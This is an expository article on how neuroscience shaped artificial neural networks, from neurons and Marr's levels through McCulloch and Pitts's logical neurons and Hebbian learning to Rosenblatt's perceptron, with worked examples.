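# Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence: how ideas moved from brains to machine learning

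## What do artificial neural networks share with brains, and what counts as borrowing?

Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence is the practice of building ideas from the study of brains and nervous systems into machines that compute and learn. It goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches. Most of today's AI, including the systems that write text and recognise images, runs on artificial neural networks, which are named after brain cells and consist of many simple mathematical functions that pass numbers to one another.

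Researchers disagree about how much artificial neural networks took from the brain besides their name. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, traced both deep learning (training networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards which actions to take) to neuroscience, and argued that drawing more on neuroscience would speed up AI research. The Harvard researcher Samuel Gershman (2024) reviewed that history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), who want the two fields to work more closely together, also call their recent connection loose.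 Judging the dispute requires some basic biology and arithmetic.

### The neuron

In the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues divide a typical neuron, or nerve cell, into three parts by function. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The cell body, or soma, sums these signals. If the total passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse travels down the axon, a long thin fibre, to other cells.

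Neuroscientists call these pulses spikes. A spike lasts one or two thousandths of a second and measures about 100 millivolts. One spike from a given neuron looks much like the next, so the number and timing of spikes carry the information, not their shape. For a short time after a spike, no input, however strong, can produce another.

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another, and its strength can change. In the most common kind, a spike makes the sending cell release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the tiny gap between the two cells. The neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, and charged particles flow through them, changing the cell's voltage. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to spike, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

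*Excitatory and Inhibitory Postsynaptic Potentials* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives the example of a cell that rests at −60 millivolts and fires at −40. The transmitter glutamate excites the cell by opening channels that pull the voltage towards 0, past the threshold. The transmitter GABA inhibits it, typically by pulling the voltage towards −70. But inhibition doesn't always subtract from the voltage. If GABA's channels pulled towards −50 instead, the voltage would rise from rest, and the synapse would still inhibit the cell because it would keep the voltage below −40.

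One excitatory spike usually raises the receiving cell's voltage by only about 1 millivolt, and the threshold for firing is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that about 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short window to trigger a new one. The effects of these spikes roughly add up until the voltage reaches the threshold, where they stop adding up and the cell fires.

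Much of what people mean by intelligence depends on the cortex, a thin sheet of neurons folded over the rest of the brain. A cubic millimetre of it holds more than 10,000 cell bodies and several kilometres of fibre. The whole human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, but estimates of the connections between them differ widely. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives about 7,000 synapses per neuron and 600 trillion in all, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* gives a total of 100 trillion.

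The word "layer" means different things for the cortex and for artificial networks. Anatomists count six layers through the thickness of most of the cortex, each with a different mix of cells. The layers of an artificial network have little to do with these six. If they resemble anything in the cortex, it is the stages through which signals pass from one cortical area to the next.

### The artificial unit

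The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit, a function of the weighted sum of its inputs:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Each input x is a number, and its weight w sets how strongly it affects the unit. The bias b shifts the weighted total up or down, and the activation function f turns the result into the output y. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* gives the usual comparison, in which weights stand for synapses, biases for thresholds, and the activation function for the cell's response.

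Suppose a unit receives three inputs, 1, 0.5 and 2, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 3, its negative weight lowers the total to −0.3 and the output becomes 0, which is the artificial version of inhibition.

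A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs but have their own weights, and its outputs serve as the inputs of the next layer. A computer handles a whole layer at once by multiplying a list of activities by a table of weights. Most operations in neural networks have this form, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, though the attention step in today's language models does not. Without the bend in f, two layers in a row would be equivalent to one layer with different weights, so adding layers would have no benefit.

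Training sets the weights automatically, using a measure of error such as half the squared difference between the output and the desired output. If the unit above should have given 1, its output of 0.7 has an error of 0.045. Gradient descent calculates how quickly the error would change if each weight rose very slightly. This slope is the output minus the desired output, −0.3, times the input on that connection, which gives −0.3, −0.15 and −0.6 for the three weights. The slope for the bias is −0.3. Each weight and the bias then move a small step in the direction opposite to their slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.83, −0.385 and 0.36, and the bias becomes −0.47. The same inputs now give about 0.89, reducing the error to roughly 0.006. Training a large network means repeating this over enormous numbers of examples.

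Adjusting the weights is harder in a network with several layers, because a weight near the input affects the error only through the units after it. Working out which connections to change is called the credit assignment problem. The standard solution in AI is backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output to compute how much each weight contributes to the error.

### What the unit leaves out

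Biological neurons and artificial units both receive many inputs through connections of adjustable strength. Each input can have a positive or negative influence, and the neuron or unit sums them and responds nonlinearly. Beyond these features, the two have much less in common.

Artificial units leave out the timing of real neurons. They have no spikes, no window in which inputs must coincide, and no recovery period after firing. Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain* notes that AI systems use ordinary decimal numbers in place of pulses. The usual defence is that each number stands for a firing rate, which seems fair for some cells. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in maggots that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches, and a single number captures that well enough. But a rate cannot capture any information carried by the exact timing of a spike.

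The formula also leaves out dendrites. It adds up all the inputs as if they arrived at the same place, whereas real dendrites can produce their own spikes and respond differently depending on where inputs land on their branches. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

Brains and artificial networks also differ in their cell types. A given neuron generally either excites its targets or inhibits them, which neuroscientists call Dale's principle. An artificial unit can have a positive weight onto one neighbour and a negative weight onto another, and units differ little except in their weights. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews three large classes of inhibitory cell in the cortex, named after the molecules they make. Parvalbumin cells act close to the cell body of an excitatory neuron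 and control its output. Somatostatin cells act on its dendrites and filter its input. VIP cells mostly inhibit the somatostatin cells, which reduces this filtering.

Of the features the formula leaves out, engineers would find chemical modulation the hardest to add. Besides the transmitters that act across one synapse, the brain uses neuromodulators, slower chemicals that spread over wide regions and change how whole circuits behave. In Etter's account, they help switch on the VIP cells when something relevant to behaviour happens, which opens the dendrites to input and lets the synapses there change. The standard unit includes none of the cell types, dendrites or chemistry that work together in this circuit.

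Tomaso Poggio of MIT, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". He is right, but neuroscientists also simplify neurons when they study brains. The first model that Gerstner and colleagues build reduces the cell to a leaky sum and a threshold, and leaves out the shape of the spike and the glia, the brain's supporting cells. A simplification is a fault only if it omits something essential, and people disagree about what is essential.

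### Which level to copy

A distinction from Marr (1982), a book on vision, explains much of that disagreement. Marr argued that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires three levels of analysis, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits our sense of a fair bill: the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for example by using Arabic numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying. The level of implementation covers what physically carries out the algorithm, which could be the register's transistors or a child with a pencil.

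Marr placed spikes, synaptic mechanisms and inhibition mainly at the level of implementation, and he thought the level of computational theory mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight "by studying only feathers", which make sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

Hassabis and colleagues used this scheme to argue that AI should copy the brain's goals, algorithms, architectures and representations, and that the physical mechanism is less relevant. They treat biological plausibility, the degree to which real neurons could carry out a given algorithm, as "a guide, not a strict requirement". They contrast this approach with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to reproduce neural circuits in detail, and with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems.

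Copying the brain's algorithms without its hardware is a reasonable policy, but the levels don't separate as cleanly as this requires. Marr himself called them loosely coupled, and he explained the coupling by comparing the wiring of brains and chips. A brain can add wires easily because they grow one by one and in three dimensions, so it has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while a conventional chip has about as many connections as logic gates. Some algorithms therefore suit the brain but not the chip, and an engineer who copies only the algorithm may end up solving a problem that only brains have.

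It can also be unclear which level a detail belongs to. If the timing of a spike is just how cells transmit a number, it is implementation, and engineers can ignore it. If the timing itself carries part of the message, it belongs to the representation, and leaving it out changes the algorithm. Marr's scheme cannot settle which is true, so this has to be investigated. The earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had four levels, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". Artificial neural networks arguably sit near this extra level. They are more committed than a bare algorithm, since everything has to pass through weighted sums, but much less committed than a cell.

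Gershman argues that to recognize an algorithm in a brain recording, a researcher must already have some idea of what algorithms to look for, and that this idea has usually come from outside biology. He points to information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical mechanics, all of which neuroscientists adopted from other fields.

### Borrowing and its look-alikes

When people say that a piece of AI is "like the brain", they may be describing any of four different histories, which are easy to confuse. As an invented example, suppose that image-recognition networks commonly contain a rule that reduces each unit's activity when its neighbours are very active, and that something similar happens in the cortex.

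If engineers built a rule into a network because they had read a report of recordings from the cortex, that is documented borrowing. If they found the rule by trial and error while physiologists, unaware of their work, measured the same operation in animals, that is independent convergence. If a reviewer remarked ten years later that the rule looks rather like inhibition between cells, but nobody has shown that neurons compute it, that is only a likeness noticed afterwards. It may be worth an experiment, but it doesn't explain where the rule came from. If physiologists got the rule from the engineers and then looked for it in the cortex, the idea moved from AI to neuroscience.

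Neuroscience helped to make the machine only in the documented borrowing, but convergence also has value. Hassabis and colleagues count it as a second benefit of neuroscience, alongside inspiration. They argue that if a known algorithm turns up in the brain, that strongly supports its place in a general intelligence. Gershman, who doubts most claims of inspiration, also calls convergence a useful clue that an algorithm is good, though neither necessary nor sufficient. The clue is weaker if the discovery was not independent, because physiologists who look for an algorithm they have just read about are more likely to report something that resembles it.

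Neuroscience has borrowed heavily from AI, and nobody in the dispute denies it. Machine learning has changed how researchers analyse brain scans, and they now use artificial networks as models of parts of the brain. Someone writing the history in hindsight can easily mistake a network that neuroscientists adopted as a model of the cortex for one that engineers copied from the cortex.

One way to tell a borrowing from a resemblance is to check whether the original paper cited the biology. Such a citation is better evidence than a recollection or a review written decades later. But authors sometimes cite the brain as decoration, and Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers have often drawn on neuroscience without acknowledging it. A commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, adds that studies that count citations may miss the influence of people who moved between the fields.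 A missing citation therefore weakens a claim of borrowing without refuting it, and other records from the time, such as letters or an author's training, can partly make up for it.

"Inspired by the brain" is too vague to check unless it specifies which mechanism was carried over. Gershman grants that inspiration will always be loose, since nobody could transfer every detail, but worries that a notion this loose ends up meaning nothing. A useful claim should specify the operation, the level of Marr's at which the two versions match, and what the engineers changed. Sometimes AI takes only a question from neuroscience. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou, in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, thinks the most important thing AI gets from neuroscience is a direction to try, while mathematics and engineering supply the method. Hassabis and colleagues concede something similar when they write that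 neuroscience has rarely given AI a finished solution. The two camps are closer here than their abstracts suggest, and differ mainly over how much credit neuroscience deserves for suggesting a good direction.

Engineers can test whether a mechanism matters to a network by deleting it, retraining the rest and measuring the drop in performance, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to one brain region. To make the comparison fair, engineers have to replace the mechanism with the best non-biological substitute and give both networks the same data and computing power, because almost any network gets worse when a part is removed and not replaced. A large drop shows that the mechanism matters to the network but not where the mechanism came from, so the test is useful only together with the historical record.

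## What did McCulloch and Pitts take from the neuron?

McCulloch and Pitts were the first to turn the neuron into a logical device, and they did so to explain the mind rather than to build a machine. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated each spike as a true-or-false statement and tried to show that a network of neurons could reason by combining such statements.

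### The psychiatrist and the logician

Warren McCulloch studied philosophy and psychology before he trained as a doctor. According to *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002), a history of his collaboration with Pitts, he spent part of the 1920s trying to define the smallest mental event, which he called a "psychon". A psychon either happened or didn't, and it happened only if its cause had happened. Its occurrence therefore amounted to a statement that the cause had happened, and several psychons could combine into more complicated statements. Around 1929 it occurred to him that the spikes of neurons behaved this way.

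If that account is right, McCulloch had the logic first and then found biology to fit it. The evidence is thin, though, because the only records of the early project are McCulloch's own reminiscences from decades later, as Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*. But McCulloch equated psychons with spikes in a letter from February 1943, so he held the idea by the time of the paper.

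McCulloch also knew real brains well. At Yale in the 1930s, he and the physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne dabbed strychnine, which excites neurons, on small patches of monkey cortex and recorded where else electrical activity appeared. Strychnine on one area could set off activity in another but not the other way around, so they could tell which way the connections ran.

Walter Pitts, about 25 years younger than McCulloch, had taught himself logic and attended classes at the University of Chicago without ever enrolling. Many of the stories about him are hard to trust, and Piccinini suspects McCulloch of spreading some of them. But Pitts certainly studied with the logician Rudolf Carnap and joined the group of Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who wanted to give biology the kind of mathematics that physics had. Rashevsky defended drastic simplification by arguing that physicists calculate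 with ideal fluids and point masses, which don't exist, and still get results that apply to real things within limits.

Rashevsky's group was publishing mathematical models of nerve networks before 1943, so the common description of the McCulloch and Pitts paper as the start of neural network research is wrong. Those models used differential equations for quantities that vary smoothly, such as the frequency of spikes. Piccinini finds no sign that anyone in the group, including Pitts, used logic to describe neurons before McCulloch arrived in Chicago in 1941. McCulloch lacked the mathematics to handle closed loops of neurons, where an event seemed to become its own cause. By McCulloch's own account, Pitts solved that problem with techniques McCulloch could not follow.

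The first pages of the finished paper review the physiology of the day in some detail. But its three references are all to books of logic, so the citations alone don't show that it drew on neuroscience.

### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts based their theory on five physical assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short period, regardless of where they are or what the neuron did before.
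3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse completely prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the network never changes.

The first was sound physiology, which Abraham traces to experiments by Keith Lucas, Edgar Adrian and Charles Sherrington. The second was a simplification, as McCulloch and Pitts knew, since they described how a neuron that has recovered from a spike sometimes becomes easier to excite than usual, and then harder.

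McCulloch and Pitts supported the third assumption with an argument from anatomy. Thick axons conduct spikes at more than 150 metres per second and thin ones at less than one, but the thin ones are usually short, so spikes from the same source arrive at roughly the same time. The assumption was essential because it let them divide time into equal steps, each one synaptic delay long, or a little over half a millisecond. Unlike real neurons, which have no common clock, the model's neurons all update together, and logic can describe each step in terms of the one before.

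McCulloch and Pitts wrote that experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition is absolute or only makes a neuron harder to fire. For their fourth assumption, they chose absolute inhibition and said they would prove that the choice made no difference. Piccinini writes that they admitted this assumption to be false, but their text is more cautious. They had no doubt that the fifth assumption was false, and wrote that learning changes the nervous system.

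Together the assumptions give a simple rule. A neuron fires at step t if none of its inhibitory inputs fired at step t−1 and

Σ nⱼNⱼ(t−1) > θ

Here Nⱼ is 1 if input neuron j fired and 0 if it did not, nⱼ is the number of excitatory synapses from that neuron, and θ is the threshold. In the paper's diagrams, a neuron needs two active synapses to fire.

The McCulloch-Pitts neuron had no adjustable weights, though later writers often say it did. Piccinini quotes the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev, who in 2000 credited McCulloch and Pitts with units that have "appropriate synaptic weights". The nearest thing to a weight in the 1943 rule is the count nⱼ, a fixed whole number. The rule has no negative weights either, since a single inhibitory spike stops the neuron from firing no matter how many excitatory spikes arrive.

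### Heat from a touch of cold

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their method with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then gone can feel hot, while one that stays feels only cold. Physiologists knew that separate receptors in the skin respond to heat and to cold. Let neuron 1 be the heat receptor and neuron 2 the cold receptor, and let neurons 3 and 4 produce the sensations of heat and cold. The two men then wrote down what the network had to do:

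N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

The network needs two extra neurons. Neuron a repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late, which gives the network a very short memory. Neuron b fires if a was active on the previous step and the cold receptor was not, meaning the cold has just stopped. Neuron b excites the heat neuron, while a and the cold receptor together excite the cold neuron. The table shows a brief touch, in which the cold receptor fires once, and a longer one, in which it fires on four steps in a row.

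| Step | Firing after a brief touch | Firing during and after a long touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | a | 2, a |
| 2 | b | 2, a, 4 (cold) |
| 3 | 3 (heat) | 2, a, 4 (cold) |
| 4 | none | a, 4 (cold) |
| 5 | none | b |
| 6 | none | 3 (heat) |

The brief touch produces heat and no cold, as it should. The long touch produces cold from step 2, with no warmth beforehand. But in the last row, the heat neuron fires after the long touch ends, because neuron b detects that the cold has stopped, just as it does after a brief touch. McCulloch and Pitts did not mention this, and by their own description a long touch should produce only a sensation of cold. The problem is easy to fix by also requiring that the cold receptor was silent at t−4 before the heat neuron can fire. The neuron then responds only to an isolated spike, and McCulloch and Pitts's method can build this network too.

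The example's timing is also physiologically unrealistic. In the network, a touch counts as long if it lasts two synaptic delays, little more than a millisecond. McCulloch and Pitts chose the number "for simplicity" and noted that quite different networks could produce the same illusion. They offered a possible mechanism, with no evidence that the skin and brain use it.

### What the theorems proved

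The first general theorem is that logic can completely describe any network without loops. To build the description, one writes a neuron's firing rule, replaces each input with that input's own rule, and repeats this until only sensory neurons remain. The process always ends because the network has no loops.

The second theorem goes the other way, from a description to a network. Four small circuits are enough: one delays a signal by a step, one fires if either of two inputs fired, one fires only if both did, and one fires if the first did and the second did not. An engineer can combine them by working outwards from the innermost bracket of a formula, as in the heat example. The third theorem limits which conditions a network without loops can realise. The condition must be false when every input has been silent, because a neuron in this theory fires only when something excites it.

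McCulloch and Pitts then proved that several of their assumptions could be changed without affecting what networks can do. If inhibition is relative, an inhibitory spike only raises the threshold, so a neuron might fire when either of two inputs is active but need both while the inhibitory neuron is firing. A network with absolute inhibition can produce the same behaviour one step later by using two intermediate neurons. One fires if either input is active, unless the inhibitory neuron blocks it, and the other fires only if both inputs are active. The output neuron fires if either intermediate neuron did.

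Other theorems deal in the same way with a threshold that rises temporarily after a neuron fires, and with inputs that add up over time. Another deals with learning. McCulloch and Pitts imagined an axon ending that at first has no effect on the next neuron but becomes a working synapse if both are ever active together. A fixed network can imitate this with a loop. When the two signals first coincide, they start a spike circulating in the loop, and from then on that spike lets the new input through.

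This is an early argument that some biological details make no difference to what a system can compute. Marr later separated the algorithm from its implementation, and the theorems make that separation precise for a few details. But the equivalent network may need more neurons and more time, and an animal that responds late may not survive. The proofs also assume that neurons work in discrete steps. For example, McCulloch and Pitts counted changes of threshold only to the nearest whole number. They also left out dendrites, placing every synapse on the cell body.

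McCulloch and Pitts warned readers not to mistake the mathematics for biology. "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation," they wrote. They believed real learning is a lasting change, because it survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. In their mathematics, learning could be replaced by a network in which a spike runs round a loop. Such a spike would be unlikely to survive a convulsion, so they had reason to reject this network as an account of the brain.

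McCulloch and Pitts were less careful at the end of the paper, where they claimed that the formal side of mental life follows rigorously from neurophysiology. Piccinini objects that matching spikes to logical formulas does not show that a spike is about something, the way a thought is. The objection seems right, because the theorems establish what networks of simplified neurons can do, while the claim about minds depends on the psychon, which McCulloch had assumed from the start.

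### Computers and automata

Neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory, which made no predictions they could test, but mathematicians and engineers took it up. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a design for an electronic computer that shaped the first generation of modern machines. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the report's only citation is to McCulloch and Pitts. Von Neumann called the parts of the machine "organs" and drew its circuits as networks of idealised neurons. In a lecture from the same year, on "The Logic of Pitts", he used these neurons to build an adder, a counter and a simple memory, and gave them more than twice as much space as Alan Turing's work.

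Von Neumann's borrowing is well documented, but its importance for computers is easy to exaggerate. The engineer Claude Shannon had shown by 1938, without reference to neurons, that logic describes electrical switching circuits, and several groups were already building computers. The neurons could even confuse engineers. Calvin Mooers, who worked on a computer for the US Navy, recalled that his team could not follow von Neumann's explanation because its concepts did not come from electronics. Von Neumann took a notation and a way of building complicated circuits from simple ones, which Piccinini identifies as a source of modern logic design. By then, little of the neuron remained beyond the threshold and the delay.

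The second line of influence began with the networks that contain loops. The 1943 paper's treatment of these was obscure and contained errors. McCulloch and Pitts compared their networks to a Turing machine, the imaginary computer with an unlimited paper tape that Turing had described in 1936. They stated, without proof, that the networks would match a Turing machine if given a tape and the means to read and write it, and that without a tape they could do less. The treatment also gave rise to a myth, which McCulloch helped to spread, that the paper had proved the networks equal in power to a Turing machine.

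In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, the mathematician Stephen Kleene (1951) asked which patterns of past input a network can recognise by firing a particular neuron. A network of p neurons, each on or off, has at most 2ᵖ states, which limits how much it can retain about past input. With a loop, it can track whether a receptor has fired an odd or even number of times, but it cannot check whether two bursts of arbitrary length contained the same number of spikes, because the count could exceed its number of states. Kleene called the patterns that such networks can recognise regular events, and generalised the networks to finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states of any kind.

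Finite automata became a basic tool of computer science. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott named McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 networks as one of the first versions of the idea, and thought that finite automata approximated physical machines better than Turing machines did. But the theory no longer needed neurons and did not depend on whether brains work like finite automata.

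### The frog's eye

McCulloch and Pitts later returned to real nerve cells, studying frog vision at MIT with Jerome Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Physiologists had usually tested the eye with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) argued that this method could miss what the eye is for. They showed the frog things it might want to eat or escape from.

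They placed the frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used a magnet on the outside to move objects over its inner surface, while an electrode recorded spikes from single fibres of the optic nerve. For each fibre, they looked for its receptive field, the part of the scene and the pattern in it that made the fibre respond.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One responded to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to small dark objects with a curved outline, a third only to moving edges, and the fourth to dimming. Most responses changed little when the light became 300 times weaker. Each group ends in its own layer of the frog's brain, and each layer forms a map of the whole retina. When the experimenters cut the optic nerve, the fibres grew back to the right layers within about three months.

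The fibres that respond to small dark objects became famous, and Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". When they moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, such a fibre did not fire. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

The results suited McCulloch's old programme in one respect. The eye sends the brain a few abstract descriptions of the image, rather than a point-by-point copy to interpret, and the wiring that produces them is inborn. Lettvin and colleagues called this built-in framework "the physiological synthetic *a priori*", after Kant's term for knowledge of the world that does not come from experience.

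The results fit less well with the idea that each spike is a true or false statement. A bug fibre fires more when the object is more sharply curved, and Lettvin and colleagues concluded that a fibre signals how much of its preferred quality is present. This is a matter of degree, which the fibre signals over many spikes. They also wrote that their findings made it unlikely that the frog's brain uses a shape-recognition scheme McCulloch and Pitts had proposed in 1947, but added that the scheme was meant for a kind of recognition that frogs don't have.

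None of this refutes the theorems of 1943. By the second theorem, anyone who can state exactly when a bug fibre fires can draw a network of logical neurons that fires under the same conditions. But no one could have learned from the theorem that frogs have such fibres, or that they sit in the eye. The four men had to record from frogs to find that out. They were prompted partly by the experiments of Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of AI, with mechanical pattern recognisers, and they thanked him for this.

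## How did changing the connections become the way to learn?

McCulloch and Pitts kept the connections in their networks fixed, although they knew that learning changes the nervous system. In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed what that change might be, and within about ten years engineers had built machines that learned by adjusting their own connections. The rules that worked best in those machines differed importantly from Hebb's.

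### Hebb's postulate

In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. The popular later summary, "cells that fire together wire together", leaves out that the first cell must help cause the second to fire, and so must be active slightly earlier. Hebb used this idea to explain how a thought can outlast the sight or sound that started it. Cells that had often been active together would form a "cell assembly", in which activity could keep circulating.

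Hebb had almost no direct evidence for his postulate, since nobody had watched a synapse in the brain strengthen as he proposed. He offered it as an assumption that would help explain behaviour. Better evidence came in 1973, when the physiologists Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo stimulated a pathway into the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories, in anaesthetised rabbits. After a few seconds of rapid pulses, a single pulse produced a larger response than before, and the increase could last for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. Later experiments showed that at many synapses it depends on a channel that opens only if the sending cell releases its transmitter while the receiving cell is already excited, which is close to Hebb's condition. By 1973, engineers had already been adjusting connections for more than a decade, based on Hebb's hypothesis.

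The usual mathematical version of Hebb's postulate is

Δw = ηxy

Here Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number.

This rule doesn't limit how large a weight can grow. Firing rates are never negative, so the weight can only rise, and a larger weight makes the receiving unit more active, so the next increase is larger still. With a single input x and output y = wx, each presentation adds ηwx² to the weight, which multiplies it by 1 + ηx². If η is 0.1, x is 1 and the weight starts at 0.5, it passes 1 after eight presentations, reaches about 59 after fifty and about 6,900 after a hundred. To stop this growth, a designer can cap the weights, let them decay, or hold their total constant so that one weight can rise only if others fall.

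### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, turned the idea into a working theory of a learning network. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he called Hebb's work a source of inspiration for much of what he proposed, but complained that Hebb had never produced a model from which anyone could predict behaviour.

Rosenblatt objected to the logical networks of McCulloch, Pitts and their followers for a different reason. The networks needed exact wiring and timing, and he thought no refinement of them would ever explain biological intelligence. He assumed that the most important networks in a newborn brain are largely random. Logic describes such a network poorly because it requires a complete wiring diagram. Rosenblatt chose probability theory, which can predict how a network will behave on average when only its general plan is known.

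Rosenblatt meant the perceptron to show properties of intelligent systems in general, without getting caught up in the "special, and frequently unknown, conditions" of particular organisms. In 1960 he said he was studying networks that "include biological nervous systems as a subclass", in an answer reprinted in *perceptron*, a book of poems and documents about him (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025).

The simplest perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a small artificial retina, and each is on or off. Each association unit receives connections from randomly chosen points on the retina, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fires if the sum of their signals reaches a threshold. The association units feed the response units, which inhibit one another so that only one stays active.

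In Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, only the last stage learned. Each association unit had a "value", which set how strongly all of its outputs counted. Later perceptrons had a separate weight on each connection to a response unit. To train the network, an experimenter showed it a picture and forced the correct response, and the active association units gained value. This rule is close to Hebb's postulate and has the same problem of growth. In Rosenblatt's alpha system, active units kept their gains forever. In his gamma system, they gained at the expense of inactive units connected to the same response, which kept the total value constant. By his calculations, the gamma system did clearly better when some responses had received more training examples than others.

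Random wiring can support learning because pictures that overlap on the retina excite many of the same association units, so what the network learns about one picture carries over to the other. Rosenblatt worked out when this helps. If the network has to tell squares from circles, an association unit that responds to one square must be more likely than average to respond to another square, and less likely than average to respond to a circle. The network's performance on new pictures then eventually matches its performance on those it has already seen. If the pictures are random patterns of dots, the network can only memorise them, and its performance falls as their number grows.

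Rosenblatt wrote in the paper that the perceptron could learn to name a colour or a shape, but would generally fail at an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square", because that depends on a relationship between objects. He compared it to certain brain-damaged patients and thought that abstraction would need a system "more advanced in principle".

### The Mark I and the newspapers

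The public heard bolder claims about the perceptron. Olazaran (1991) recounts the episode in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drawing on interviews with many of the people involved. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, announced it to the press in July 1958, before the machine existed. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field. It identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

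The demonstration suited the perceptron well because the network could use only the overlap between images, and squares on the left overlap with other squares on the left. Olazaran points out that the perceptron could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the same field.

Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he was partly to blame. The Times also reported his prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech, and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. His perceptron could neither recognise people nor translate speech, although neural networks now do both.

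His group then built the real machine, the Mark I, which filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable weight was a variable resistor turned by its own electric motor.

### Learning from errors

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule that changes the weights only when the network makes a mistake. For a response unit with output o and correct answer t, both either 0 or 1, the rule is

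Δw = η(t − o)x

The weights of a unit's active inputs rise if the unit should have fired but did not, and fall if it fired when it should not have.

Suppose a unit has two inputs and has to learn "or", which means firing if at least one input is on. It fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and the bias b learns like a weight whose input is always 1. Let η be 1, start everything at 0, and present the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in turn, over and over. The unit makes four mistakes before it gets everything right:

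| Inputs | Output | Correct answer | w₁, w₂, b after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that the rule will find a setting of the adjustable weights that classifies every training example correctly, if such a setting exists and every example keeps recurring. The rule needs only a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said he did not believe the theorem at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing the result.

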